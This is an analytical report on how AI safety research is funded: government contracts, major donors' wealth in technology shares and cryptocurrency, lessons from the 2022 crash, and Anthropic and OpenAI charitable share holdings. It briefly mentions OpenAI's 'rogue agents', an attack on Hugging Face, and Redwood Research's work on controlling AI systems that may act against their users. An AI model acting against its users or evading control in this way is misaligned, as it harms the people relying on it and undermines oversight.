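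Government contracts are steadier than sales to AI companies. Method Security's customers include US Cyber Command, and it has a $30 million award from the US Space Force, according to Help Net Security's *Method Security raises $140 million to deploy AI cyber defense* (2026). But awards of this type usually require matching money, some of which may have to come from private investors, so they still depend partly on the venture market. Irregular and Gray Swan also work with governments, so some of their income does not depend on AI companies.

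Laws can create demand for safety testing that lasts through a slump. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by simulated attack. The companies can do much of this testing themselves, although the voluntary code that accompanies the law calls for outside evaluators in many cases. An AI company short of money would have a strong reason to meet the legal minimum with its own staff.

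Insurance could have a similar effect if insurers covered only AI systems that had passed independent tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already ties its cover for AI agents to a safety standard, but it is itself a venture-funded start-up. Some larger insurers have sought permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, which could push businesses towards specialist cover and the tests that come with it, or leave them uninsured and no more likely to pay for testing.

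Businesses that use AI agents are a larger source of demand. The research company Gartner expects spending on securing AI to reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7 per cent from 2026, and nearly $7.7 billion in 2028, according to The Paypers. The forecast assumes that businesses keep adopting agents, which an AI market downturn could slow. Demand from businesses also favours some kinds of safety work over others. A bank will pay to stop an agent leaking its customers' data, so Gray Swan's filters and Apollo's monitoring tools have a market beyond the AI companies. Few banks would pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its makers, and a safety company that relied on banks to survive a drop in investment would probably do less of it.

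## Major donors' fortunes in technology shares and cryptocurrency

Safety research that no customer will pay for depends mainly on donations, most of which come from a handful of people. These donors made their fortunes at Facebook, Skype and Google or in cryptocurrency, and some also bought early stakes in Anthropic.

### The largest funders

A Manifund bulletin updated on 1 November 2026 covers 13 funders. By its figures, they gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026.

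| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who provides the money | Source of the wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Meta and Asana shares |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | The foundation itself | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises | Not published |
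| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Not published | Not published |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors | Not published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | Skype, cryptocurrency and AI start-ups; Meta |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Mostly as above |
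| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Several donors | Not published |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | Google shares |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | About $10 million | Jan Beckers | Technology investing |
| Three smaller funders | $7 million | $23 million | Various | Various |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1,852 million** | | |

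Some money is counted twice in the 2026 total. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the three smaller funders, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gives partly through Manifund. Traceable overlaps come to less than 1 per cent of the total. There could be larger overlaps involving Longview, because it mostly advises wealthy people on which grants to make, and they may also give through other funds.

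The 2026 figures are also much less certain than the 2025 ones. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, so its $250 million is an estimate. Longview has taken down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's $100 million is the maximum for everything it funds, including animal welfare, and Astralis's figure is a planned amount. These four funders account for $650 million of the table's expected total of $852 million from funders other than Coefficient.

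### Coefficient's share

Coefficient provided 72 per cent of the listed funding in 2025, and the table implies 54 per cent for 2026. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the 2026 share would be 62 per cent, and higher still if the other funders miss their targets.

Coefficient's own figures are close to the bulletin's, which include its general catastrophic-risk fund, but are defined differently. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. With the $351 million figure, Coefficient's 2025 share would be 69 per cent.

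It is unclear whether the $1 billion for 2026 includes biosecurity grants. Manifund describes it as money for all catastrophic risks, which would include engineered pandemics. In September, however, Coefficient said it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it counted more than $150 million of biosecurity grants separately. If the $1 billion includes those grants, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding would be about 50 per cent.

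The billion dollars is also a total of commitments, some of which cover several years. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient committed $352 million in August, about two months before the sell-off. Its grantees can therefore pay many of their salaries in 2027 even if Coefficient approves much less that year. They would run short when those grants expire.

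The field looks more concentrated when funding is counted by fortune instead of by organisation. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which donors share evaluators. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna provided about a fifth of Coefficient's giving in 2025. If the same is true of its AI grants in 2026, the couple's money makes up about 45 per cent of the table's total. If they fund all of Coefficient's AI work, their share is 56 per cent.

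### What Moskovitz and Tuna own

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, and later Asana, a maker of work-management software. He and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff and relies on Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away.

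Nobody has published a full list of their assets. Forbes put Moskovitz's net worth at $10.6 billion in February 2026, according to InfluenceWatch, but such estimates can miss a lot. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* records a November 2022 exchange, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. Its head, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that public estimates substantially understated the available money because they left out what was already in foundations, and that Meta shares were a smaller part of the portfolio than some people seemed to assume. Moskovitz replied that Bloomberg's estimate was close but missed about $3 billion of foundation assets, and that the Forbes figure was about half of Bloomberg's.

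Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic and has reportedly moved that stake to a nonprofit. He has not published the size of the stake. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, one thousandth of Anthropic would be worth $1.5 billion, so even a tiny stake could change how much the couple can give. Estimates of Moskovitz's personal wealth would probably not include a stake that already belongs to a nonprofit.

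Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026. If Good Ventures provides four-fifths of that, it will spend $1.6 billion, or 12 per cent of a fortune consisting of the Forbes figure plus $3 billion of foundation assets. Roughly half of the $2 billion is an exceptional allocation to global health charities, so the normal rate is closer to 6 per cent. If the fortune fell by 40 per cent and spending did not change, the 12 per cent rate would rise to about 20 per cent and the 6 per cent rate to about 10 per cent. These rates would be lower if the Anthropic stake is large.

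Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna plan to give away virtually all their wealth within their lifetimes, so a high payout rate is not the concern for them that it would be for a foundation meant to last forever. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes Good Ventures as eager to give faster. In the letter, published in March, Coefficient also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but six months later it expected that giving to almost triple.

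### What Tallinn and Schmidt own

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said that he keeps much of his wealth in cryptocurrency, but he publishes neither the amount nor the size of his remaining Anthropic stake. In 2020 he promised to give, in each year from 2021 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Because he tied his promise to the price of ether, he probably owns a good deal of it.

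If Tallinn still owns much cryptocurrency, those holdings lost value in the autumn of 2026 while his Anthropic shares gained. Bitcoin's December low was about 60 per cent below its October 2025 record of about $126,000. Whether his gains outweigh his losses depends on the sizes of the two holdings, which are not public.

Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund has changed much less than crypto prices. The fund distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. In the main 2026 round, Tallinn provided $34 million and Moskovitz provided the rest, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz. The fund announced those grants on 30 September, a week before the sell-off began, so they are not evidence of how Tallinn will respond to it.

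Eric Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and still owns a large stake in its parent company, Alphabet. Schmidt Sciences may give $20 million to AI safety in 2026, which would be less than 0.2 per cent of his fortune of more than $10 billion. He could easily afford the grants even if Alphabet's shares halved. A change in his priorities would matter more, since most of the foundation's AI money goes to other work, including speeding up AI progress.

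Schmidt Sciences was also late with grant decisions before markets fell. It had promised summer 2026 decisions on two calls for AI safety proposals but had announced no winners by 1 November. The head of the programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation in July.

A research group can have several funders and still depend on the same few sources of wealth. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, and argues that diverse funding will help it withstand changes in funding conditions. Three of the supporters are Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The other two are the Frontier Model Forum's fund, which AI companies back, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has itself received large grants from Coefficient. The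 five would not all cut funding at the same time, but hardly any of the money comes from outside the technology industry.

### When Meta and cryptocurrency fell in 2022

Meta's shares lost 64 per cent of their value during 2022, and at their low in November they were 77 per cent below their September 2021 record. Bitcoin fell by 64 per cent during the year, ether by about two-thirds and Asana's shares by about four-fifths. Moskovitz's Asana stake had been worth $7 billion in December 2021, according to Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021).

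Open Philanthropy had made its plans while these prices were high. Its largest commitment was to GiveWell, which recommends highly cost-effective global health charities. It gave $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021 and tentatively planned to give $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Axios reported that Open Philanthropy expected to continue at that level indefinitely, largely because Moskovitz's net worth had risen sharply.

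By July 2022 Open Philanthropy estimated that its available assets had fallen by about 40 per cent since the end of 2021. It cut the 2022 allocation to GiveWell's charities to $350 million. GiveWell, which also expected less from other donors, planned to fund only programmes that did about ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people, up from six times.

Open Philanthropy chose to cut GiveWell's share because a modest rise in the standard for grants rules out many grants for things like mosquito nets but leaves most research grants above the cut-off. GiveWell's charities can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such things with only a gradual loss of effectiveness, so many of their grants sit close to the cut-off. Returns to research fall faster, so fewer research grants sit close to it. In Open Philanthropy's example, the first $10 million for a research group does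 2,000 times as much good as the same money given to someone on an average American income, but the next $10 million does only 500 times as much because there are too few specialists to hire.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Open Philanthropy still increased its giving in 2022, recommending over $650 million, up from roughly $400 million in 2021, but it had aimed to double the 2021 figure. The estimated effect of donors' wealth on giving therefore depends on whether the 2022 total is compared with the 2021 total or with the target.

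| Open Philanthropy's grants in 2022 | Expected | Actual | Change | Pass-through from a 40% fall in assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's charities, against the plan | $500 million | $350 million | −30% | 0.75 |
| All grants, against the plan | About $800 million | Over $650 million | −19% | About 0.5 |
| All grants except GiveWell's, against the plan | About $300 million | About $300 million | None | About 0 |
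| All grants, against 2021 | About $400 million | Over $650 million | +63% | None, since giving rose |

The $150 million shortfall matches the cut to GiveWell's charities, so AI safety and other causes seem to have received about what Open Philanthropy had planned for them as a group. These sums are rough because they rely on rounded totals and a tentative plan. Assets fell further after the July estimate, as Meta's shares nearly halved again by early November. Using that larger fall would give a lower pass-through.

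AI safety grantees felt the effect later. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the part of its work that included AI safety until it could set a higher standard. The fall in Meta and other shares was part of the reason, but FTX's collapse had also left many groups looking for a new funder, and Open Philanthropy's own spending had been rising fast. It lifted the pause in January 2023. Because these causes overlapped, nobody can say how many of the later rejections the market caused. A reasonable estimate of the first-year effect on the whole budget is about 0.5, measured against the plan, but the effect on AI safety was probably smaller.

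### How long the recovery took

Meta's shares were back above their end-2021 price by the end of 2023 and set a record in January 2024, and Bitcoin set a record that March. Funding for GiveWell's charities recovered much more slowly. Open Philanthropy planned to give them a total of $300 million from 2023 through 2025, and its first allocation for 2026 was $175 million, about a third of what it had once expected to give every year indefinitely.

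In July 2026 it raised that allocation to $1 billion, which Coefficient Giving (2026) called a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state". It based the increase largely on higher expectations of future giving by Good Ventures and other funders. GiveWell had also reported that Good Ventures had more assets than before and wanted to spend them faster.

The slow recovery cannot all be due to the crash, because Moskovitz's shares had rebounded long before 2026. Meanwhile, Coefficient more than doubled its AI safety giving, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. After the first year, its view of which causes deserved the money seems to have mattered more than its wealth. A chart in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* also shows little correlation between Moskovitz's wealth and the organisation's spending. That is weaker evidence than it might seem, because spending was growing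 from a low base for most of that period and was small relative to his fortune. At today's much higher payout rate, a long slump would force a choice about spending sooner.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published yearly totals start in 2023. The fund has organised about $216 million of gifts since 2019, including $173 million from 2023 to 2026. That leaves about $43 million for the first four years, or roughly $11 million a year. In 2023, right after the crypto crash, it distributed $33 million, three times that average. The fund may have given less in 2022, but the crash did not stop its giving from growing.

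Tallinn's promise also lessened the effect of the price fall, because it was tied to ether's lowest price each year. Ether fell by about two-thirds during 2022, but its lowest price that year, about $1,000, was above the 2021 low of about $700. The minimum he had promised therefore rose from about $14 million to about $20 million. The minimum would have fallen if it had been tied to the year's highest price or to the price on 31 December.

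### Commitments that fade or stretch

Jed McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency as a co-founder of Ripple and Stellar. His foundation, the Navigation Fund, once announced it would give $20 million a year to AI safety, which would have made it the fifth-largest funder in the 2025 table. Manifund found no sign that the money had been given, and the plan is no longer on the fund's website. McCaleb's other foundation, Astera, says it mainly backs one AI safety group, Simplex.

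There is no evidence that falling prices ended the plan, and bitcoin was rising for most of 2024 and 2025. Donors can also drop plans because they lose interest, change staff or decide that a field has enough money. A forecast that counts every announced sum as income will be too high even if markets do well.

A donor can also give much less each year without breaking a commitment by spreading it over more years. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to his GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, which works out to about €17 million a year over three years or €7 million a year over seven.

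Under a matching condition, one donor's losses can also reduce what other donors give. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders contributed $10 million. Had they dropped out, the round would have lost his money too. The round is now expected to distribute about $45 million, so the condition probably helped to attract donors this time. In a slump, the same offer could double a shortfall.

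### Equity that goes to a malaria charity

On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced a default rule for the shares it receives when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies. It and Good Ventures will donate them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. This is meant to protect the independence of Coefficient's grants for AI policy, since a funder that owned shares in AI companies could profit from the rules its grantees propose.

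If Coefficient puts $20 million into a start-up that tests AI models, it has spent that money, as it would with a grant. If the start-up later quadruples in value, the malaria charity gets shares worth $80 million, and if it fails, the charity gets nothing. A crash or boom in start-up valuations therefore cannot change Coefficient's AI budget through these shares. The charity carries the market risk and may have to wait years to sell, because private shares have few buyers.

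The charity has acknowledged that the shares' value is uncertain. In August, Coefficient separately granted it $212 million for nets to be distributed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. That grant does not depend on the price of any start-up.

The rule covers what Coefficient invests in but not the Meta shares that helped to create the fortune, so the main exposure remains. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, relies on a Coefficient grant, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This argument fits the future better than the present, because most of Coefficient's money has so far come from a Facebook fortune, and Meta is only partly an AI stock. The argument will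 become stronger if Anthropic's founders and staff, who have pledged large amounts of their shares to charity, become major donors to Coefficient.

### Astralis and independence from AI companies

The Astralis Foundation has gone further than Coefficient by refusing some donors altogether. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis is a British organisation with a Swedish sister foundation, and it funds work on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China. It pools money from "well over a dozen" donors in several countries, and no single donor dominates. In a job advertisement of August 2026, it said that it had raised more than $60 million since January and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year.

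Pooling protects Astralis against the loss of any one donor. If 15 people gave equal amounts and one withdrew, it would lose about 7 per cent of its income. If Moskovitz and Tuna withdrew, Coefficient would lose around 80 per cent, based on its 2025 figures. But Astralis does not publish how its donors made their money. Its rule excludes AI companies' employees, not their shareholders, so someone who made a fortune on Nvidia shares could contribute. A dozen technology investors would probably all lose money at the same time, so having many donors protects Astralis less against a market fall than against one donor deciding to stop giving.

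Astralis refuses company and staff money, which also limits where it can find replacements if its own donors cut back. If Anthropic's shares hold their gains, its employees may soon be among the few technology donors with more to give than they had in October, but Astralis would have to look elsewhere.

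## Charitable money held in Anthropic and OpenAI shares

The staff money that Astralis refuses may become part of the largest charitable fortune in technology. Anthropic, its seven co-founders and its employees have set aside or promised roughly a fifth of the company's shares, worth about $280 billion at the November offer price, for public purposes. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Only a small part of this money has reached working charities so far.

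### Who holds the shares

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. It promised the fund 5 per cent of its shares, and the board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The prospectus gives the fund 846,840,960 shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At the $83 offer price, these are worth about $70 billion.

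Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. If the baseline is the offer price, the first threshold is $124.50, and the shares closed above that on 4 December, at $126. The board could then add about 340 million shares, which would bring the fund to $149 billion. A 52 per cent rise in the share price would have more than doubled the fund's value. Under the reported terms, the fund would keep the added shares if the price fell again.

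The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which lets it pay groups of people directly as well as nonprofits, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). It is not a charitable foundation, so the payout rules for American foundations do not apply, and Anthropic could spend nothing from it for years.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, at three to one for early hires and one to one for later hires. Olson reported that about half the staff take part. Zinner explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the company makes its match in Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no general vote.

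Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of 241 million to 245 million shares apiece on 30 September, or 1.7 billion in total. At the offer price the pledges were worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The founders can revoke the pledges, which are voluntary, but they could also fulfil them without losing control of the company. Each can part with 98 per cent of his or her stock before losing a vote in the special share they hold together, according to Mint.

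Anthropic said that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff programme together amount to roughly 20 per cent of its shares. Subtracting the fund and the founders' pledges leaves about 7 per cent, or 1.2 billion shares, for staff gifts and the company's match. This remainder is approximate because it includes any rounding error in the 20 per cent figure.

| Anthropic shares for public purposes | Number | At $41.50 (half the offer price) | At $83 (offer price) | At $126 (close, 4 December 2026) |
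|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion | $107 billion |
| Co-founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $56 billion | $112 billion | $170 billion |
| Staff gifts and match | About 1.2 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| **Total** | **About 3.4 billion** | **$141 billion** | **$282 billion** | **$427 billion** |

These values can change quickly. In March 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion. The pledges were worth three times that when the company listed eight months later. They would return to the March figure if the shares fell to about $28, which is 78 per cent below their 4 December close.

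The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson valued the stake at $130 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in early December, the stake would be worth $325 billion, $39 billion less than at the company's earlier target. Issuing shares to new investors would also dilute the stake slightly.

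### From a share to a grant

A research group cannot pay salaries with shares that nobody is allowed to sell. Before an employee's stock can fund a grant, the employee has to earn the shares, wait until the lock-up allows a sale or gift, donate them to a charity or charitable account, and choose a cause. Someone then has to sell the shares and send the money.

Technology companies usually grant shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them in stages over several years. Employees who leave early or lose their jobs in a slump normally forfeit any unvested shares.

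A lock-up limits insiders' share sales for a period after a listing. Anthropic's lock-up let staff sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and lets them sell another 35 per cent after the first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. KSL reported that many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Under the prospectus, staff and other early shareholders can sell their shares in stages, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists. Up to 316 million shares became available on the first trading day. Further batches follow on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, counting from 18 November, when Anthropic set the share price. Shareholders can sell up to 1.7 billion more after the annual results. The largest batch, up to 3 billion shares, becomes available after the results for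 the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May, whichever is earlier.

That batch is three times the 980 million shares in the public offering. The prospectus warns that such sales, or the expectation of them, could push the price down. Many donors will therefore become free to give when the most sellers are competing for buyers.

After these first opportunities, most staff can sell only under a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, so if they decided during a crash to sell and donate the proceeds, the price could fall further before they could sell.

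Many staff gifts will probably pass through donor-advised funds. A donor irrevocably gives assets to one of these charitable accounts, takes a tax deduction, and recommends grants later. Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy, whose chief executive, Adam Nash, expects AI workers to give sooner than earlier generations did, though he has a commercial interest in that forecast. American law sets no deadline for emptying these accounts.

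Money that has reached a charity is fairly safe. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, a bankruptcy court would not claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares the way some FTX grants were clawed back.

| Step, as of 4 December 2026 | Public Benefit Fund | Co-founders | Staff | OpenAI Foundation |
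|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the shares | Done | Done | Partly, as vesting continues | Done |
| Free to sell or give | Terms unclear | 1.4% sold in the listing | 10% since 19 November | OpenAI not listed, so private sales only |
| Shares held by a charity | No, by a company subsidiary | No large transfer announced | Partly | Done |
| Cause chosen | Examples only | Each founder decides | Each donor decides | Disease and AI resilience, among others |
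| Grants paid | None announced | Few public | Few public | Begun, with at least $1 billion planned for 2026 |

The founders each received about $280 million before tax from selling shares in the listing. They could use that cash to fund safety research before the spring, despite the lock-up.

### An example: 1,000 shares

Suppose an employee who joined Anthropic early gives 1,000 shares to a donor-advised fund. The company adds 3,000, so the account receives 4,000.

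| Share price | Employee's 1,000 shares | Company's 3,000 shares | Total gift | Total for a later hire, matched one for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $41,500 | $124,500 | $166,000 | $83,000 |
| $83.00 | $83,000 | $249,000 | $332,000 | $166,000 |
| $126.00 | $126,000 | $378,000 | $504,000 | $252,000 |

The match makes the gift four times as large but doesn't reduce its exposure to the share price. If the price halves before the account sells, the gift loses half its value, a pass-through of exactly 1. An account that sold on 4 December would have kept its $504,000 whatever happened to the price afterwards. If the same employee's shares were locked until May, the charity would bear any fall in the price between December and May.

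The match could also take longer to turn into cash. Class N shares that investors bought privately at the time of the listing do not automatically become freely tradable, and if similar limits applied to the matching shares, a buyer might demand a discount. At a 10 per cent discount, the gift on 4 December would have been worth $466,200.

The account also does not have to spend the money quickly. If it paid out a tenth of its balance each year, the first year's grants would total about $50,000 at the December price and under $17,000 at half the offer price.

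### Ransohoff's $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate of AI philanthropy in May 2026. She added up the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, got about $370 billion, and assumed that they would pay out 10 per cent a year:

annual giving = charitable assets × payout rate = $370 billion × 10% = $37 billion

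At OpenAI's valuation of about $850 billion that spring, the foundation's stake would have been worth some $220 billion, well over half of the total. In early December, the same holdings were worth about $645 billion, based on the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking and Anthropic's share price of $126. That figure includes the company's match as part of the staff's giving. The Public Benefit Fund would be additional, since Anthropic announced it five months after the estimate.

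| Charitable assets | Giving at a 1% payout | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $185 billion (May values halved) | $1.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $370 billion (May estimate) | $3.7 billion | $18.5 billion | $37 billion |
| $645 billion (early December) | $6.5 billion | $32 billion | $65 billion |
| $740 billion (May values doubled) | $7.4 billion | $37 billion | $74 billion |

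Ransohoff noted that the total could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. TNW took this as a sign of how far the total could also fall. Reaching $100 billion on doubled assets would require a payout rate of 13.5 per cent. But valuations had risen so much by December that halving them would lower the estimate only to about $32 billion, slightly below its original level.

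The payout rate is the weaker of the two assumptions. American private foundations must generally spend about 5 per cent of their assets a year, and many spend little more. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, which is 0.3 per cent of a $325 billion stake. At 10 per cent it would have to give $32.5 billion a year. It cannot easily do that while OpenAI is unlisted, because it would need private buyers for the shares.

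Past giving by the very rich also suggests a lower rate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency. David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to honour their pledges eventually.

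A low payout rate can protect grantees in a crash. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake lost half its value, the foundation could still give $1 billion a year by spending 0.6 per cent of the stake instead of 0.3. A donor who already gives away a tenth of a fortune each year would find it much harder to keep grants steady. Large donors with low payout rates are therefore the least likely to cut their grants because of a crash, provided they can still sell some shares.

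### How much would go to safety

Nobody has published a split by cause, but the stated priorities suggest that most of this money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's main example of what its Public Benefit Fund might support is help with AI's effects on jobs. It said that "bolder approaches may be needed" beyond the $200 million it had already committed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic also said it would continue its safety and interpretability research in-house. The fund is not allowed to pay for lobbying or political campaigns, which rules out some work on AI regulation.

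Anthropic's other corporate gifts follow the same pattern. TNW lists $200 million pledged with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits. A company that already employs safety researchers has less reason to support others through its charitable fund, and outside safety groups have good reasons not to take the money.

The founders have said little about which causes they will support. Dario Amodei has argued that the rich have a duty to help with the inequality AI may cause and warned of wealth concentration that "will break society", according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one co-founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

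AI safety groups are more likely to get money from the staff. Many staff have ties to effective altruism, and nearly 30 registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026. But effective altruists also support malaria nets and animal welfare, and staff who let an adviser choose for them may fund mostly those causes. Coefficient, for example, told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million for global health and wellbeing from donors other than Good Ventures. Some staff prefer to give to political campaigns. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates, and the company had given $20 million to a group that backs supporters of AI regulation.

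Of the four, only the OpenAI Foundation has anything close to a measured share of its spending going to AI safety. Manifund estimates that the foundation will spend $250 million on AI safety in 2026, a quarter of the $1 billion it planned to spend. The foundation has hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease, so health will be a major competing use of the rest.

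The founders' pledges and the staff gifts, with the match, come to about $212 billion at the offer price. What they would add to safety funding each year depends on two unknown percentages:

| Payout rate | 5% of grants go to safety | 20% of grants go to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | $106 million | $424 million |
| 5% a year | $530 million | $2.1 billion |
| 10% a year | $1.06 billion | $4.2 billion |

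All of these sums would halve if the share price fell to $41.50 and rise by about half at the December price. For comparison, the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, so Anthropic donors could add almost nothing to the field's funding or more than triple it. A post that circulated among effective altruists in April 2026 predicted tens of billions of dollars in total for AI safety. If a fifth of the grants went to safety, giving that much would take about a decade at a 5 per cent payout and much longer at 1 per cent.

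A shortage of people who can evaluate grants may also limit spending. By one count, only 30 to 60 people seriously evaluated AI safety grants in early 2026. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and approved more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. At that pace, 30 to 60 evaluators could handle $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

Because grant evaluators are in short supply, a fall in share prices might not reduce safety grants by much. If donors wanted to give $4.2 billion a year to safety and evaluators could approve only $2 billion, halving the donors' wealth would barely reduce the grants. If donors wanted to give only $500 million, the same fall could halve the grants. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore matter to safety groups mainly if donors turn out to have modest sums to give, or if the field has hired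 enough evaluators to distribute all the money.

### Outside scrutiny and the companies' valuations

Some safety groups examine the AI companies whose shares could fund them. When OpenAI wanted outside analysts after the Hugging Face attack, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at its offices with two METR researchers. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. If the next round of such grants comes from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, as TNW expects, a fall in AI valuations would reduce funding for checks on AI companies while the need for them was growing.

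The first part of the argument is simple arithmetic and applies to any group that relies on these donors. Whether the need for outside checks would grow depends on the kind of crash. A company short of money may rush out a product or cut its safety staff, which would make outside checks more important. If AI had stopped improving, there would be less for outsiders to find.

In the extreme case, Anthropic could cause its own shares to fall. According to Fore, the company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. If that happened, the Public Benefit Fund, the founders' unsold shares and the unsold shares donated by staff would become worthless. Safety groups would lose a large source of money for examining the other companies that would presumably still be building AI.

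Dependence on these donors could also affect what the groups study, even while prices are high. Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and gives $10 million a year to a group that tests the company's models. If the group finds a serious fault and the shares drop by 5 per cent, the donor loses $50 million, or five years of the grant. The donor could be honest and still find it easier to support a group that studied something else. A donor-advised fund that sells donated shares as soon as it receives them no longer has this conflict, but the donor usually still owns other shares in the company.

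Transformer, which receives most of its funding from Coefficient, expected Anthropic staff to favour evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work in their donations, and to give little to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Anthropic's scaling policy requires that the outside bodies reviewing its safety claims have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for possible reviewers.

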